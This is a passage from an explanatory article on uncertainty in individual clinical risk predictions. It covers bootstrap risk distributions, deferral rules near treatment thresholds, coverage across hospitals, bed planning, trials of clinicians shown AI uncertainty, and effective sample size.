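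Riley and colleagues obtained that distribution by bootstrapping. Its median is 0.043, so the bootstrap models tended to give lower risks than the original equation. Because the distribution is skewed, averaging over it raised the figure to 0.047, as it raised Sam's. The change of decision therefore depends on treating the bootstrap distribution as describing which risks are plausible for this patient, as a Bayesian would treat a posterior.

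The decision matters little for a patient so close to the threshold. If the mean of 0.047 is right, the expected net harm of having the biopsy is only 0.06 times the harm of one unnecessary biopsy. The effect can add up across many patients. Sadatsafavi and Riley found that, in small and medium samples, switching from plug-in risks to posterior means improved clinical utility as much as a noticeably larger development sample would have.

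### The dispute over showing intervals

Riley and colleagues want models to supply an interval with every risk estimate, even when the estimate alone guides the decision. A doctor could then see how strong the evidence is. If 60% of a patient's risk distribution is below the threshold and 40% above it, the doctor might look for more information before acting. Reviewers could also use the intervals to spot models built on too few patients.

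The patient groups consulted generally wanted to know how uncertain their own predictions were. A representative of a group for Ewing sarcoma, a bone cancer, recalled a consultant giving a "70% chance of survival" and wondered how reliable the figure was. The representative said an interval might have led to different treatment.

Riley and colleagues cite critics, including Michael Kattan, later joined by Thomas Gerds, who object that a probability already expresses uncertainty. A patient told that their risk of death is 0.3 already knows that they could live or die. A range around the 0.3 adds a second layer of uncertainty, which may confuse the patient without helping them choose. The International Patient Decision Aids Standards collaboration also advises caution, because people may find this kind of uncertainty distressing and hard to understand.

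Riley and colleagues accept much of this and do not recommend showing every patient an interval by default. Both sides also accept the decision rule, which uses only the mean risk. They disagree about whether anyone can act on the uncertainty around the estimated risk.

The two patients with a mean risk of 0.06 show when more data could change a treatment decision. It would change nothing for the patient whose risk is known. The other patient's risk is either 0.02 or 0.10, and a doctor who knew which would treat only at 0.10. If the harm of an unnecessary treatment is counted as 1, knowing would raise the expected gain from 0.20 to 0.50, so the information is worth up to 0.30.

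However, that information has to come from more development data, not from another test on the patient. A test moves the patient into a smaller group with a different risk. The earlier blood test, for example, split patients with a risk of 0.3 into groups with risks of 0.1 and 0.5. With a threshold of 0.2, that test would change the decision for half of them, however narrow the original interval was. Width alone is therefore a poor guide to who needs another test. A wide interval is a better reason to consult a clinician who knows something about the patient that the model does not.

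### Deferring patients near a threshold

The most common rule is to defer a decision when the interval includes the threshold. Fanconi and colleagues did this in their chemotherapy study, with a threshold of 0.2. *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size* explains why width matters less when the interval doesn't include the threshold. If doctors prescribe statins above a ten-year risk of 0.1, an interval of 0.3 to 0.95 may be acceptable, because every value in it leads to the same prescription. An interval of 0.05 to 0.3 is narrower but may not be acceptable, because it includes values on both sides of the threshold.

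The threshold can also differ between patients. Riley and colleagues imagine a prostate cancer risk of 0.005 with an interval from 0.001 to 0.10. A man of 85 with several other illnesses might decide against a biopsy, while a healthy man of 40 might worry about the upper end and ask for more information.

This use requires intervals that are reliable for patients near the threshold, and good average coverage can hide poor coverage in that group. *Good Practice Guide for quantifying uncertainties for machine learning models* (2026) warns that a clinician will be overconfident if an interval labelled 95% really has an 80% probability of containing the true value. If such an interval ended exactly at the threshold and misses were equally likely on each side, the probability that the true value lies beyond the threshold would be 10% instead of 2.5%.

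This problem can be worse at a new hospital. In the next table, a patient has a risk of 0.15 at an average hospital, and the threshold is 0.20. As in the earlier calculations, the log-odds vary between hospitals with a standard deviation of 0.3.

| Posterior SD of the log-odds | Interval for an average hospital | Defer? | Interval allowing for hospital differences | Defer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
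| 0.4 | 0.07–0.28 | Yes | 0.06–0.32 | Yes |
| 0.2 | 0.11–0.21 | Yes | 0.08–0.26 | Yes |
| 0.1 | 0.13–0.18 | No | 0.09–0.25 | Yes |

The model in the last row was developed on about 16 times as many patients as the one in the first. Its interval is too narrow to trigger deferral, although the risk at the new hospital has about a 14% chance of exceeding 0.20. At a hospital two standard deviations above average, the patient's risk would be 0.24, but the doctor would neither treat nor review the patient and would see no sign of a problem on the screen.

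In the ovarian cancer models of Barreñada and colleagues, training on 10,000 patients instead of 400 reduced the average share of models that disagreed about surgery from 6% to 1% when only the sample varied. When the modelling choices, measurements and hospitals varied too, the share fell only from 12% to 11%. A deferral rule based only on sampling error would therefore send far fewer patients for review as the sample grew, even though reasonable models still disagreed about surgery almost as often.

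### Deferring by the cost of a mistake

A developer can also choose which patients to defer without using an interval. Bench (2026), in *From Confidence Scores to Decision Consequences*, ranked predictions by their expected cost. The model looked for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes, in signals of the kind wearable devices record. One version of the cost model weighted a missed case about 3.6 times as heavily as a false alarm, which puts the threshold at 0.218.

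A common rule defers the patients whose probability is closest to 0.5. Under Bench's loss function, patients with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.22 both receive a positive result, with expected losses of 0.5 and 0.78 false alarms respectively. The patient at 0.22 should therefore be deferred first, but the rule defers the patient at 0.5 first.

Ranking by cost generally led to cheaper decisions when the two kinds of mistake had very different costs and the system kept most of its predictions. The benefit varied when Bench added noise to the signals, which also made the probabilities less well calibrated. Bench counted only the costs of the predictions the system kept, assuming that repeating a measurement costs almost nothing. The savings would be smaller if each deferral took up a cardiologist's time.

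### Planning beds

Hospital managers planning beds need to know how many days a group of patients will stay in total, not which patients will stay longest. Average coverage is enough for this, and because length of stay is measured, managers can check it by counting how many stays fall inside their intervals. They should also check coverage for group totals.

In Ward and colleagues' study, mpox patients stayed in hospital for about 7 days on average, and the middle 95% of stays lasted from half a day to 32 days. For 100 such patients, a 95% interval for total bed-days is roughly 700 ± 225, because long and short stays largely cancel out. Adding up the limits for each patient would give a range of 50 to 3,200 bed-days, which is too wide to be useful.

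An error in the estimated mean affects every patient in the same direction, so it does not cancel out in the total. Uncertainty about the mean accounts for 0.3% of the variance for one patient, about 23% for the total of 100 patients and 74% for the total of 1,000. A model could therefore pass a coverage check on individual stays with almost no allowance for epistemic uncertainty, and still give intervals for the ward's total that are much too narrow.

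### Do clinicians decide better when they see uncertainty?

Even a reliable interval helps only if people respond to it sensibly. Encouraging recent evidence comes from a randomized trial, *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester, Rowell and colleagues, 2025), in which pharmacists checked filled prescriptions in a web-based mock task. Those who saw the AI's uncertainty decided faster and had some protection against bad advice to approve the wrong medication. When the AI didn't show its uncertainty, bad advice made their performance worse. Showing uncertainty could also lead to unnecessary double-checks, but rechecking a pill bottle does much less harm than giving a patient the wrong drug.

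Other studies found that clinicians relied too much on the AI. Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, tested 28 healthcare professionals on breast cancer decisions. High confidence scores increased their trust but also led to overreliance, which lowered their accuracy. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five experts classifying blood cells saw an uncertainty score with every prediction and still agreed with wrong predictions in 12 of 30 responses (40%). Some of those wrong predictions had low uncertainty scores, so the display itself was misleading. The 40% figure is rough because the study had only five experts.

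In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians reviewed AI outlines of spinal tuberculosis on MRI scans. With uncertainty information, their average trust score rose from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5, and their review time fell from 45 to 39 seconds. These changes are beneficial only if the outlines deserved the extra trust, which the ratings don't measure.

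*Clinician-in-the-Loop Smart Home System to Detect Urinary Tract Infection Flare-Ups* (2025) reports a survey of 42 nurses, who found the system's own prediction intervals easier to interpret than the wider ones from a simpler method. One nurse thought the system could help with decisions "given more information on the accuracy". That condition is sensible because users can see an interval's width but not its coverage.

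Hiding doubtful predictions also has side effects. *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction* (2025) randomly assigned clinicians to see AI predictions with or without the doubtful ones hidden. Hiding them reduced the harm from inaccurate predictions but changed the balance between false positives and false negatives. A hospital that defers patients to clinicians therefore cannot assume that the clinicians will decide as they would have without the AI.

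The format of the uncertainty information may matter as much as its content. In an earlier experiment on skin cancer screening, Cao, Liu and Huang (2024) found that showing calibrated uncertainty was not enough by itself, but people adjusted their reliance better when they saw it as a frequency. Few of these studies tested an interval for a patient's risk. A randomized trial of about 100 participants, listed by the University of California, San Francisco, should provide more direct evidence. It will test whether showing 95% confidence intervals changes diagnostic accuracy, and whether the effect differs when the AI is misleading.

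### Effective sample size

Thomassen, Hackmann and colleagues (2025), in *Effective sample size for individual risk predictions*, propose replacing the interval with a number of patients. They ask how many people exactly like this patient would give an equally precise estimate if a doctor simply calculated the share who had the outcome. For a predicted risk $\hat p$, the answer is

$$N^{*}=\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{\text{Var}(\hat p)}$$

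Sam's effective sample size is the outcome variance divided by the posterior variance, 0.040/0.00033, or about 120. The model learned from 500 patients, but its estimate for Sam is only as precise as a death rate measured in about 120 people like Sam. The effective sample size is also the inverse of the epistemic share of the outcome variance, which was just under 1% for Sam.

Thomassen and colleagues fitted five types of model to the 23,034 US patients in GUSTO-I. All five ranked patients from other countries about equally well, with an AUC of 0.82 or 0.83, but their effective sample sizes were very different:

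| Model | Median effective sample size | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 2,532 | 12 | 63,125 |
| Elastic net (a penalized regression) | 1,930 | 59 | 6,299 |
| XGBoost (boosted decision trees) | 353 | 3 | 2,595 |
| Neural network | 193 | 2 | 942 |
| Random forest | 4 | 1 | 1,643 |

The highest value exceeds the number of patients in the data. This happened only at extremely low predicted risks, where the logistic formula uses so much information from other patients that its estimate is more precise than a simple death rate could be.

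A doctor might tell a patient that a prediction is "effectively based on" a certain number of similar people. Thomassen and colleagues expect this to prompt useful questions, such as whether any of those people were women. But the number measures how precise the prediction is, and the data may not contain any such group.

Barreñada and colleagues suggest that models could at least withhold predictions with an effective sample size below 10. Predictions that just meet this minimum are still very uncertain. At a predicted risk of 0.3, an effective sample size of 10 corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.14, so the true risk could plausibly be below 0.1 or above 0.5. The rule also doesn't depend on the treatment threshold.

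Effective sample size assumes that the model is correct, so it has the same weakness as a credible interval at a new hospital. For a patient with a risk of 0.30 and a posterior standard deviation of 0.05 on the log-odds scale, the effective sample size is about 1,900, but it falls to about 51 after allowing for differences between hospitals.

### Reporting guidelines and regulators

Thomassen and colleagues note that TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 guideline for reporting prediction models, mentions reporting the uncertainty in individual predictions. Reviewers use PROBAST and its update for AI models, PROBAST+AI, to judge a study's risk of bias. Riley and colleagues argue that reviewers should rate a model as high risk if its estimates are very uncertain, especially if nobody has done a good external validation.

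Medical device regulators in the US, the UK and Canada address the problem partly through sample size. They have set out ten principles of Good Machine Learning Practice, and the number of patients is directly relevant to at least three.

A developer asked to report uncertainty or to use enough patients could do both without demonstrating coverage, because neither requires checking whether the intervals contain the true risks of simulated patients.

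Outside researchers often cannot check the intervals either, because most published models give only a single risk for each patient. Riley and colleagues want developers to release what is needed to reconstruct the uncertainty, such as the bootstrap models or the variances and covariances of the coefficients. A hospital could then calculate intervals for its own patients and see how many of those intervals cross its treatment threshold.
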